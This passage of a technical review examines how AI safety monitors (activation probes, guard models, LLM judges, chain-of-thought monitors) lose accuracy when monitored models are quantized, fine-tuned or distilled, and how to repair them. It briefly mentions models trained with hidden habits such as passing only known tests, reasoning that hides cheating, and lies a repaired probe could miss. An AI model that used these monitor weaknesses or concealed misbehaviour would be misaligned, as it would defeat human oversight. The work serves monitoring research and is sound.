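w · (Ah′) + b = (Aᵀw) · h′ + b

The repaired monitor is therefore an ordinary linear probe with a new direction, Aᵀw, and costs no more to run than the old one.

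Duan tested this repair method on 216 cells, using alignment prompts that didn't overlap with the test prompts. In 105 cells the probe wasn't stale enough to need repair. The method repaired all of the other 111, of which 51 were privacy cells. The privacy probes returned to an AUROC of 0.853–0.861 (0.855 before the update), and the harmfulness probes to 0.954–0.958 (0.951 before the update).

The recovered scores are better evidence than the perfect count, because the criteria for a repair were lenient. A probe passed if it regained half of the lost AUROC or ended above 0.70. Under the second condition, a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.80 could pass without improving. The scores above are the best label-free results, though, and an operator would need labels to choose the best of several maps.

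Two control maps, a random rotation and a map fitted to shuffled pairs, made the probes much worse. The shuffled pairs matched each updated activation with the original activation for a different prompt. The repair therefore depends on information about how each prompt's activation moved. The repair map was fitted without labels, so it couldn't have learned a new cue for harmfulness or privacy. This makes the repair stronger evidence of drift than the retrained probes are.

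The method requires a working copy of the original model and access to the activations of both the original and modified models. The prompts should resemble real traffic, and the operator may need many of them. Activations in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions, so an unrestricted least-squares map needs at least 3,584 prompts to have a unique solution. Restricting the map, for example to rotations, reduces that number. The operator still needs a small labelled test set to confirm that the repair worked.

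When the label depends only on the prompt, training a new probe is often simpler than realigning the old one, because the team that built the probe can run its old labelled prompts through the new model without relabelling them. Realignment is more useful when that data is unavailable, for example because another company built the probe or the prompts contained private information.

Duan's experiments don't test one risk of using this method on a probe that detects lying. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model lie in response to a type of question it used to answer honestly. If the alignment prompts include such questions, the map learns to turn the lying model's activations into the honest model's. The repaired probe could then miss the new lies.

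### Predicting which probes to recheck

A company with dozens of probes may not want to test each one after every update. Duan trained models to predict the change in AUROC from information available before anyone tests the updated model. The inputs included the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the two classes in the original activations.

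Some of this is easy to guess without machine learning, since fine-tuning hurts more than quantization and privacy probes do worst. Duan therefore compared the predictors with lookup tables, such as the average loss for the same update and layer. The score was the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The target, set in advance, was to beat the best table by at least 0.05 in two of four tests, each of which held back part of the data.

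| Held back from training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |

The predictor met the overall target but missed the margin on an unseen model, a test in which it was trained on one of the study's only two models and predicted results for the other. This test matters most to a company with a different model, which would have to build its own record of updates and losses before the ranking became reliable.

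In Duan's study, rechecking the 30% of cells with the highest predicted risk caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler ways of choosing cells did. Duan recommends using the predictor only to decide what to check first, and advises rechecking probes after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization.

### Tests on other models

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* qualifies the finding that quantization does little harm. On Qwen2.5-7B, the one model it shares with Duan's study, 8-bit and NF4 compression lowered the AUROC of frozen probes by at most 0.3 points. On Qwen2.5-3B, they reduced it by an average of 2.3 and 3.6 points respectively across six layers. Most of that loss came from a single layer, so an operator whose only probe read that layer would have seen a much larger drop than the average. The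 paper's alternative probes, which describe each prompt by its distance from a set of reference examples, lost at most 0.4 points when they combined all six layers.

Evidence from a larger model is less direct. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, built probes that detect attempts to extract private information from an AI agent, such as an insurance assistant with access to a customer's medical details. They tested them on Qwen2.5-32B at NF4, 8-bit and 16-bit precision. At every precision, accuracy was above 90% in all but the earliest layers and reached 100% in the middle ones. But they don't say whether they moved one probe between precisions or trained a new one for each. The result therefore shows that the signal is easy to read in a quantized model, but doesn't establish that a probe trained before quantization can still read it.

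*DECK* (2026), a study of false answers, has the same limit. It trained separate probes on NF4 and 16-bit copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the two sets of probes gave similar results. The two copies' final-layer activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

Das and Fioretto tested frozen probes after fine-tuning. They trained probes on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and applied them to its developer's fine-tuned chat version. Probes at several later layers stayed accurate, but those at most layers did worse. Results were similar for a coding model and for the 14B version. Das and Fioretto recommend training new probes after fine-tuning, since doing so takes few resources.

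In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found almost no loss from the same step. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them to the matching chat models. On XSTest, the AUROC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027, although the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 34 degrees. All four probes improved on a second set of prompts that was not used to train them.

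The frozen probes scored well partly because instruction tuning made unsafe prompts easier to recognise. New probes trained on the chat models scored 0.010 to 0.027 higher, so the frozen probes still missed some of the available accuracy. Tsatsos also used validation data to choose a good layer for each probe, whereas Duan counted all six layers equally.

Tsatsos tested Qwen2.5-14B and its chat version, as did Das and Fioretto, but the two studies reached different conclusions. Their probes detected different things, and privacy probes were also the most fragile in Duan's study. Their measures differed too. Das and Fioretto report accuracy, which, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. Either difference could explain the disagreement, and neither study separates their effects.

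Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from much larger models in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They trained probes to separate true from false statements about cities, numbers, translations and general facts. They then fine-tuned the models on invented documents to give them hidden habits, such as promoting themselves or writing code that passes only known tests. When the statements appeared in a chat without a system prompt, the frozen probes' average AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.899 on Qwen3-14B and from 0.982 to 0.939 on Llama-3.3-70B. The worst result on Qwen was 0.835.

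On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, the probe's score stayed at 1.000. But this test covered only one fine-tuned habit and used plain statements outside a chat, which were also easier for the other two models. That is too little evidence to conclude that probes on large models don't go stale.

Nutter and colleagues also used the probes to test whether the models could still tell real people, companies and products from fictional ones. On Qwen3-14B, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65, but the model's answers had also changed. The average probability it gave to made-up things being real had risen from 6% to 60%. The probe therefore got worse as a measure of what is true, but if it is meant to measure what the model believes, some of its new classifications may have been correct. On Llama-3.3-70B, the same probability rose from 21% to 71%, yet the probe's AUROC fell only from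 0.84 to 0.82, so a change in a model's answers isn't enough to show whether the probe got worse or tracked a change in belief.

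## Reusing a probe on a distilled or different model

A fine-tuned model keeps its architecture, so a frozen probe can at least run on the new activations. Whether it can run on a distilled student depends on how the developer built the student. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned existing models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, on about 800,000 samples written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. A probe from Llama-3.1-8B can run on the student fine-tuned from it, but a probe from DeepSeek-R1 can't. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) describes how Meta cut parts out of Llama 3.1 8B to make models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, then trained them to match the next-token scores of the 8B and 70B models. Neither teacher's probe fits these smaller students directly.

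### A probe from the student's starting model

Tsatsos tested the easier case by applying the XSTest probes from four base models to the students that DeepSeek trained from them. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.010, even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 30 to 35 degrees. On prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench, the change ranged from −0.015 to +0.042.

By the earlier formula, a rotation of that size should leave a frozen probe with 82–86% of the separation between the classes. But these probes kept 88–98% of what a new probe could find, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores. The rotation wasn't specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most rotated by similar amounts.

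Oddly, training on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples did less damage than training on the 256 refusal examples in the previous section. Tsatsos's choice of layers and the averaging of activations over the last eight tokens may each explain part of the difference. The type of training may matter too, since DeepSeek's samples mainly taught reasoning, while the refusal examples changed how the model handles the requests that the probe is meant to detect.

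The threshold held up less well than the ranking. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of benign but harmful-sounding OR-Bench prompts when applied to the base models, and 38–68% when applied to the students.

### Why a teacher's probe cannot be copied

The first obstacle to reusing a probe is that activations can differ in width between models. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, one for each dimension of the activation, so it can't be applied to Qwen2.5-3B, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions.

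A distilled model may also encode the same information at a different depth. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) trained probes to recover a list of numerals from the activations of a teacher and its student. In the teacher, accuracy rose from 8% at layer 5 to 70% at layer 7. In the student, it rose from 5% at layer 2 to 60% at layer 3. Copying a probe to the layer with the same number would therefore miss the signal, and matching layers by relative depth would only be a guess.

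Two models with the same width and depth can still use different axes. If you rotated every activation inside a model and adjusted the weights to compensate, the model would give the same answers, but a probe trained before the rotation would read the wrong direction. Nothing in training pushes two separate models towards the same axes.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, so a probe trained on one can run on the other unchanged. Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm tried this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. On trivia questions, the copied probes had an average AUROC of 0.480, compared with 0.966 for ordinary probes on their own models. On a safety task they averaged 0.497. Some results were far below chance, including one probe's score of 0.196, which means it ranked about four in five pairs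 of positive and negative examples backwards. The copied probes did somewhat better, at 0.639, when each model had to judge whether its own reply was safe, but the results varied widely between runs.

### Measuring angles to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos get around all three obstacles by describing each activation through its relation to a fixed set of texts, called anchors. Both models read the same anchors. For a text x, the method joins the activations from all L layers into one long vector:

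g(x) = [h₁(x), h₂(x), …, h_L(x)]

It then measures the angle between this vector and the vector for each of the k anchors:

R(x) = [θ(x, a₁), θ(x, a₂), …, θ(x, a_k)], where θ(x, a) = arccos( g(x) · g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖) )

R(x) has k numbers in a fixed order, one per anchor, regardless of the model's width or depth. The probe is an ordinary linear classifier trained on R(x) in the first model. To use it on a second model, the operator runs the anchors through that model once, without labels, and computes the angles there.

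Suppose there are three anchor prompts: how to bake bread (a₁), how to open a lock without a key (a₂) and how to steal a car (a₃). Their activations are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0, 1) in model A, which has two dimensions, and (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.87, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) in model B, which has three. A probe trained on model A computes the score s = θ(x, a₁) − θ(x, a₃) and raises an alarm when s is positive.

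| Prompt | Model | Activation | Angles to a₁, a₂, a₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to break into a parked van | A | (0.17, 0.98) | 80°, 20°, 10° | +70 |
| How to break into a parked van | B | (0.20, 0.95, 0.24) | 76°, 19°, 18° | +58 |
| How to make pizza dough | A | (0.97, 0.26) | 15°, 45°, 75° | −60 |
| How to make pizza dough | B | (0.10, 0.20, 0.97) | 13°, 49°, 78° | −65 |

The two models' activations look unrelated, but the angles are similar and the probe gives matching verdicts. Rotating all of a model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves every angle unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others changes the angles, so the method works only if the two models arrange the texts in roughly the same pattern.

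### Transfer between independently trained models

The safety experiments used six chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model replied to 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of mostly harmful requests, and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, which contains real user conversations. Llama Guard 3 labelled the replies, and the probes learned to predict these labels from the replying model's activations. 600 training prompts served as anchors. A second pool of four models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, attempted maths problems, and the probe predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the final answer would be correct.

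Bakker and Louizos treated each model in turn as the target and tested probes from the other models in its pool on it. They report the average result over all those probes, and also the result for the probe that performed best on the other source models. Selecting that probe uses no labels from the target.

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Transferred, average | Transferred, selected |
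|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Maths correctness | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Using anchors lowered accuracy only slightly, and on maths it raised it. Moving a probe to another model lowers performance more, especially recall. At a 10% false-positive rate, an anchored probe on its own model had a recall of 82% on BeaverTails and 66% on Toxic-chat, compared with 63.5% and 53% for a selected probe from another model. Without the selection rule, transferred probes had a recall of 55% and 48%. Even these transfer figures assume a threshold set with labelled replies from the new model, which an operator moving a probe without labels wouldn't have.

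The BeaverTails result is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.046, and some models' test sets contained very few unsafe replies. Only 2% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies were unsafe, or about four out of 200. Scores also depend heavily on the source model. A Llama-3.1-8B probe scored 0.829 on Mistral-7B, but a Mistral-7B probe scored 0.429 on Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompts changed as well as the model, selected probes scored 0.651 from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and 0.796 in the other direction.

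Bakker and Louizos then applied the safety probes to three models outside the pool. New anchored probes trained on each model show how much a probe could detect there.

| Target | Toxic-chat, new probe | Toxic-chat, transferred | BeaverTails, new probe | BeaverTails, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.896 | 0.876 | 0.951 | 0.792 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.869 | 0.726 | 0.856 | 0.630 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.731 | 0.669 | 0.852 | 0.575 |

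The Toxic-chat columns are more reliable, because 9–12% of those replies were unsafe, compared with 1–5% on BeaverTails. On Toxic-chat, the probe transferred to OLMo scored almost as well as OLMo's own probe. The transferred probe scored lowest on GPT-OSS, but much of that is because the signal there is hard to detect even with a new probe. Gemma had the largest drop from its own probe's score to the transferred probe's. *Rift* (2026) reports higher scores, 0.87 to 0.98, for a deception probe moved between model families with a similar method.

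### A readable signal that the old probe misses

The clearest failure was on the maths task, where probes from the four-model pool scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, barely above chance. A new anchored probe trained on GPT-OSS reached 0.787 using the same angles to the same anchors as input. A linear classifier could therefore identify correct solutions from those angles, but the combination of angles that indicated a correct solution in the other models didn't do so in GPT-OSS.

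Even if a property is easy to read in two models, one probe may therefore not work on both. Transfer to the same model can also depend on the probe, as trivia probes from the six-model pool transferred well to GPT-OSS, with an average AUROC of 0.944 for predicting the correct answer. Bakker and Louizos suggest that GPT-OSS's mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's weights, may have contributed to the maths result. GPT-OSS was the only model with this design in the maths test, so they can't separate the design's effect from that of other differences in training.

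An operator needs some labelled examples from the new model to detect such a failure before using the probe. Checking whether the anchors lie in a similar pattern in both models requires no labels, but in the safety experiments this similarity had a correlation of only 0.15 with transfer performance, too weak to be useful.

### Anchored probes after quantization and fine-tuning

Bakker and Louizos also tested whether anchors protect a probe when its own model is updated, using the refusal fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 described in the previous section. The table gives the range of average changes in AUROC, in points.

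| Model and update | Ordinary probes | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, quantization | −3.6 to −2.3 | −2.6 to −2.3 | −0.3 |
| 3B, LoRA and QLoRA | −9.8 to −8.0 | −7.4 to −4.0 | −4.2 to −3.3 |
| 7B, quantization | −0.3 to −0.2 | −0.4 to −0.2 | −0.1 to +0.1 |
| 7B, LoRA and QLoRA | −8.1 to −4.8 | −13.0 to −6.5 | −1.2 to −0.1 |

The anchored probes that combined six layers were much more stable, but the anchors may not account for most of the improvement. Anchored probes that used a single layer did worse than ordinary ones on the fine-tuned 7B model. The experiment didn't test an ordinary probe on the same six layers together after an update, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from using more layers.

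Small choices in the method also mattered. Using the cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself raised the probe's loss on the fine-tuned 3B model to between 6.3 and 7.7 points. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model gave mixed results, and it increased the loss on the 3B model from about 3.5 points to about 6 after training on 512 examples. Keeping the old anchor activations was safer for the fine-tuned model, but an operator moving the probe to a different model has to recompute them. The study doesn't test a heavily distilled student of the same size, which falls between these two cases.

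### Evidence from teachers and their students

No published study appears to have set out to test a teacher's safety probe on its student. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) compares probes on a teacher and students of several sizes, but trains a new probe for each. Those probes could still detect six properties of a text, such as whether it is in French or contains code, even in a student only 128 dimensions wide, and accuracy changed by an average of 1.27 points. The student kept the information, but these results can't show whether the teacher's probe would have found it.

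Some of the models in Bakker and Louizos's experiments are teachers and students, though the paper doesn't present them that way. One experiment moved anchored probes among Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Meta had used the two larger models to train the smallest. The probes predicted which of two answers to a general-knowledge question was correct. On the 1B student, the 8B teacher's probe scored 0.512 and the 70B teacher's scored 0.505. A new probe trained on the student reached only 0.682, so the student had little signal for any probe to detect. In the opposite direction, the student's probe scored 0.865 on the 8B model and 0.948 on the 70B. Another experiment tested probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B, another student, scored near or below chance, including the one from its 8B teacher, even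 though a probe trained on the student itself did well.

Bakker and Louizos suggest that probes from larger models rely on distinctions that the 1B model lacks or encodes differently. Alternatively, the transferred probes may mostly detect which answer the model is about to choose, a signal that transferred almost perfectly between models in the same study. Such a probe would appear to detect truth in a strong model, whose chosen answer is usually correct, but would fail in a weak one. This would fit the rank correlation of 0.98 between a target model's accuracy and the scores of the probes it received. If so, the failures are weak evidence about probes for harmful requests, but they are a bad sign for lie detectors, which are most useful when the model's answer is false.

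The safety pool contained one teacher-student pair, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Transfer averaged 0.849 within model families and 0.808 between them. The within-family average covers both directions of transfer and includes two Qwen models, so it only hints that shared ancestry helps.

Results from independently trained models show that a probe can transfer between models that share no weights, so transfer from teacher to student is plausible. These results don't set a lower limit on the probe's accuracy after distillation, because a student can compute the same outputs differently from its teacher, and students are often small models like those on which transfer failed.

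### Translating the activations, or keeping the old model

Instead of anchors, an operator can fit a linear map from the new model's activations to the old model's, much like the label-free realignment described earlier. The map can be rectangular, so the models can have different widths. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted such maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on neutral text. Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the target model. If a probe trained on the target would score 0.90, the transferred one would score 0.82 to 0.86. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a learned map to transfer probes from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter one. It reports that they worked reasonably well on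 most datasets, but not on those about programming code or language. Retraining the probes fixed those cases.

The operator can also run the new model's replies through the old model, with the old probe attached. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested this with probes that detect invented facts. Scores on text from other models were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the model's own text. This method requires running a second model on every reply. The probe also has no access to the internal activations of the model that wrote the reply, so it can't detect deception that leaves no trace in the text.

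## Text monitors when the monitored model is compressed, distilled or updated

Unlike a frozen probe, a text monitor (an output classifier, LLM judge or chain-of-thought monitor) is affected by an update only through what the model writes. The updated model may misbehave more or less often, or its style may change in a way that causes the monitor to make more mistakes.

### Why the alarm count is ambiguous

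Suppose a share q of transcripts contains misbehaviour, and the monitor has recall r and a false-positive rate f. Then

alarm rate = q · r + (1 − q) · f

If 1% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 1.8% of all transcripts. If that share rises to 2.6% after the monitored model is updated, misbehaviour may have doubled, or the model's new style may have raised the false-positive rate to 1.8%. The table shows both cases for 100,000 transcripts, along with a third in which the number of alarms hardly changes.

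| | Bad transcripts caught | Bad transcripts missed | False alarms | Total alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 800 | 200 | 990 | 1,790 |
| Misbehaviour doubles | 1,600 | 400 | 980 | 2,580 |
| False-positive rate rises to 1.8% | 800 | 200 | 1,782 | 2,582 |
| Misbehaviour doubles and recall halves | 800 | 1,200 | 980 | 1,780 |

Reviewers can tell these cases apart by labelling transcripts. In 100 random alarms, they should find about 62 genuine ones if misbehaviour has doubled, but only 31 if the false-positive rate has risen. If misbehaviour has doubled and recall has halved, labelling alarms doesn't help, because 45% of them are genuine both before and after the update. Reviewers then also have to label transcripts that the monitor passed, and in 1,000 of those they should find about 2 bad ones before the update and 12 after it.

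### Good answers don't guarantee safe ones

Developers often check a compressed model's general quality first and test its safety only if something looks wrong. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this shortcut on 45 compressed copies of six open models from four families, with up to about 7 billion parameters. The copies used AWQ, GPTQ or GGUF, the last a file format popular for running models on personal computers. Kadadekar measured quality in three ways, including BERTScore, which compares a reply with a reference text. The safety tests covered refusals, truthfulness, social bias and jailbreaks.

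Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, correlating each pair across the copies of each model. Every pair correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. If the signs for the six models were random, each pair would have a 97% chance of such a split, so we would expect about 35 of the 36 to split. The result shows that quality is an unreliable guide to safety in these models, but not that the relationship truly reverses from one model to another.

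The individual failures are more convincing. Kadadekar calls a copy a hidden danger if its quality falls by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate drops by at least 10. Nine copies met this definition, and one more narrowly missed it because its quality fell slightly too far.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
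| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near miss) | 2-bit GGUF | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The number of bits alone doesn't explain the pattern. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies, all 4-bit, were hidden dangers, but none of the six 4-bit GGUF copies was. Kadadekar added the AWQ and GPTQ results to earlier GGUF evaluations, so differences in the software that ran the models may account for part of the gap.

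Other studies found much smaller effects. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested Gemma-7B on English jailbreak prompts. The original gave safe replies 92.9% of the time, and the AWQ, GPTQ and two 8-bit copies stayed within one percentage point of that. The SmoothQuant copy gave invalid replies to 99.8% of prompts and no unsafe ones, so a monitor that counted only unsafe replies would have recorded an improvement. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 8-bit GPTQ had no measurable effect on refusals of harmful medical requests in five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At 4 bits, the damage varied by model and was worst in BioMistral-7B, a model fine-tuned for medicine.

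Compression can also change how a model refuses. In Kadadekar's study, copies that refused less often tended to write longer refusals with more varied openings. This could mislead a monitor that looks for stock phrases. Kadadekar counted refusals with both a phrase-matching rule and an LLM judge. The two refusal rates differed by 65 percentage points on the 4-bit GGUF copy of Mistral-7B.

The list of hidden dangers also depends on the choice of measure. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, matched the first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels, and Kadadekar reports that relabelling changed none of the ten classifications. But by the first judge's labels, refusals changed by at most 8.2 points in any 3-bit copy, so the 3-bit Llama wouldn't count as a hidden danger. The largest AWQ and GPTQ drops are far above the cutoff by either measure.

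Kadadekar proposes using the change in refusal style to decide which copies need a full safety test. The Refusal Template Stability Index combines four features:

- the share of refusals that use the most common opening
- the share of openings that are unique
- how evenly the refusals are spread across openings
- the average length of a refusal

With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged all ten dangerous copies for testing and classed 23 of the 45 as low risk. The best single feature, the share of unique openings, flagged nine of the ten.

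The evidence for the index is thin, because Kadadekar chose its features, weights and cutoff using the same 45 copies used to test it. Recalculating the weights with each copy left out in turn gave the same result, but the features and cutoff stayed fixed. A rule based only on format does almost as well. Testing every AWQ, GPTQ, 2-bit and 3-bit copy would also have caught all ten and left 22 untested. Kadadekar advises recalibrating the index for other models and software, and doesn't treat a low score as proof of safety.

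Looking inside the models didn't identify the dangerous copies. In every compressed copy examined, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original model's, even in copies that refused far less often.

### Whether explanations still reveal what shaped an answer

A chain-of-thought monitor relies on the model's text reflecting what influenced its behaviour. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined how quantization affects this in six Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. One test added cues that favoured a particular answer and counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't reflect them. The test resembles a monitor's task but involved neither a monitor nor misbehaviour.

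Quantization lowered the share of faithful explanations by an average of 3.4 points. More than half of that came from one copy, a 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B, whose score on one dataset fell from 90.0% to 41.8%. Without that copy, the average drop is 1.6 points, calculated from the published scores. The 8-bit GPTQ and AWQ copies of the same model scored slightly above the original on that dataset.

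It isn't clear what went wrong with the 4-bit copy. It scored better than the original on two of three datasets on a second measure, which compares how much each part of the prompt contributes to the answer and to the explanation. A faulty build could produce this pattern, and so could a change in style that affects only the first test. Either way, an operator using that copy could not have relied on the small average.

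Wang and colleagues also asked 48 people to rate explanations. They generally found those from the full-precision models more coherent and trustworthy. The LLM judges' ratings mostly agreed with one another, especially on coherence, but correlated only weakly or even negatively with the human ratings. Human readers may therefore notice a change after compression even if the ratings from several LLM judges show none.

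### Reasoning traces after distillation

Distillation can improve a student model's answers while making its reasoning less accurate. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to medical exam questions. They scored the most common of 64 sampled answers to each question, and fine-tuning raised accuracy from 74.7% to 84.4%.

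They then split one reasoning trace per question into steps and asked another model, Kimi-K2.6, to judge each step. They showed it the question, the correct answer and a single step at a time, and told it to ignore tone and fluency. Among the steps it labelled correct or wrong, the share of errors rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. The teacher's error rate was 17.3%. Even when both versions of the student chose the right answer, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

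Other judges gave different rates, but all found an increase, of between 7.7 and 19.8 points. A clinician who labelled 150 steps without knowing their source found error rates of 27.4% before distillation, 40.7% after it and 2.4% for the teacher. Error rates rose less in larger students, from 31.5% to 37.9% in Qwen3-14B and from 22.8% to 30.6% in Qwen3-32B. With a weaker teacher, the 8B student's error rate rose to 41.1%.

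Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learns to write like an expert without learning all the facts its explanations rely on. A multiple-choice answer doesn't show whether the student has those facts right. Mistral-7B, which began with much lower accuracy, made fewer errors after distillation, so the effect doesn't hold for every model.

The study measures factual errors, not deception or other misbehaviour. Still, it suggests that a monitor which treats false statements as signs of deception could have a higher false-positive rate on the student.

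*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) describes a signal that behaves very differently on a distilled model. The method pauses a reasoning trace after each step, samples five short continuations, and measures how much their final answers disagree. It flags the trace if disagreement never rises by more than a tiny tolerance from one step to the next. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, flagged traces from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached the right answer 9.6 percentage points more often than unflagged ones.

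The flag fired on 56.3% of that model's traces but only 1.3% (17 of 1,319) of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's. An operator who sent every unflagged trace for review would therefore review 44% of the first model's traces and almost all of the second's. The signal predicts only whether an answer is correct, so this isn't a misbehaviour test either. It also requires access to the model to generate the continuations, so it isn't purely a text monitor.

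The experiment compared two separate models, not one model before and after distillation. The distilled model writes longer traces, which gives disagreement more chances to rise, and the experiment stopped its reasoning after 600 tokens, often before it reached an answer. But a more flexible version of the signal, the number of times disagreement rose, still predicted errors in the distilled model, so an operator could keep that score and choose a new threshold.

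### Training that makes reasoning easier or harder to monitor

Some updates directly change how much a model's reasoning reveals. After OpenAI penalised suspicious reasoning in the experiment described earlier, a monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training a model to shorten its reasoning can also weaken the link between the reasoning and the behaviour. To restore it, they rewarded models for reasoning that carries information about the output. This recovered most or all of the lost monitorability in three models with deliberately degraded reasoning.

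In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe how hints, added evidence or pressure in the prompt affected their answers. They found that three training methods generally made the models' reasoning easier to monitor, and that a common measure can exaggerate how well a monitor detects such influences.

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer to 20 of 100 questions without a hint, and to 50 with one. Assume the hint caused 30 of the 50 and the other 20 would have happened anyway. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 30 of the 50 cases, it may have caught all 30 that the hint caused, or only 10 of them plus the 20 unrelated cases. Its recall on the cases the hint caused could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, but the common measure gives 100%.

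The two limits can lead to opposite conclusions about whether training helped. On one task, training Qwen3.5-4B raised the score based on the upper limit by 12.45 points but lowered the score based on the lower limit by 6.22. A developer who compares only the upper limit before and after an update could mistakenly record an improvement.

### Compressing the monitor itself

Guard models are language models too, and operators compress them for the same reasons. Compressing a guard model does not change the monitored model's text, but the guard may classify that text differently. Meta released an early compressed guard model in 2024 for use on phones. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) describe reducing the model from 2.8 gigabytes to 440 megabytes by removing 4 of its 16 layers, storing its weights in 4 bits and cutting its output vocabulary from about 128,000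 tokens to the 20 it needs. They also trained it to imitate the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3.

In English, the small model did slightly better than the uncompressed 1-billion-parameter version. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are genuine, rose from 0.899 to 0.904, and its false-positive rate fell from 9.0% to 8.4%. But the false-positive rate rose in six of the other eight languages tested and stayed the same in the other two. In French it rose from 1.2% to 7.2%, and F1 dropped from 0.939 to 0.873. In Indonesian the false-positive rate rose from 8.3% to 12.1%, or 38 more false alarms for every 1,000 harmless messages. Because Meta changed so much at once, these figures don't isolate the effect of quantization.

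A more recent test comes closer to isolating it. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *MobileGrail*, built a guard model with 2 billion parameters for AI agents that operate a phone. It checks each action before the agent carries it out and can block actions such as sending money to the wrong person. They tested the guard at three precisions on 210 harmful tasks, which contained 290 violations, and 210 harmless counterparts. An interception counts only if the guard labels the action unsafe and blocks it, so the interception and miss rates don't add up to 100%.

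| Precision | Violations intercepted | Violations missed | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 71.4% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 8-bit | 72.4% | 18.3% | 11.0% |
| 4-bit | 71.0% | 22.1% | 10.5% |

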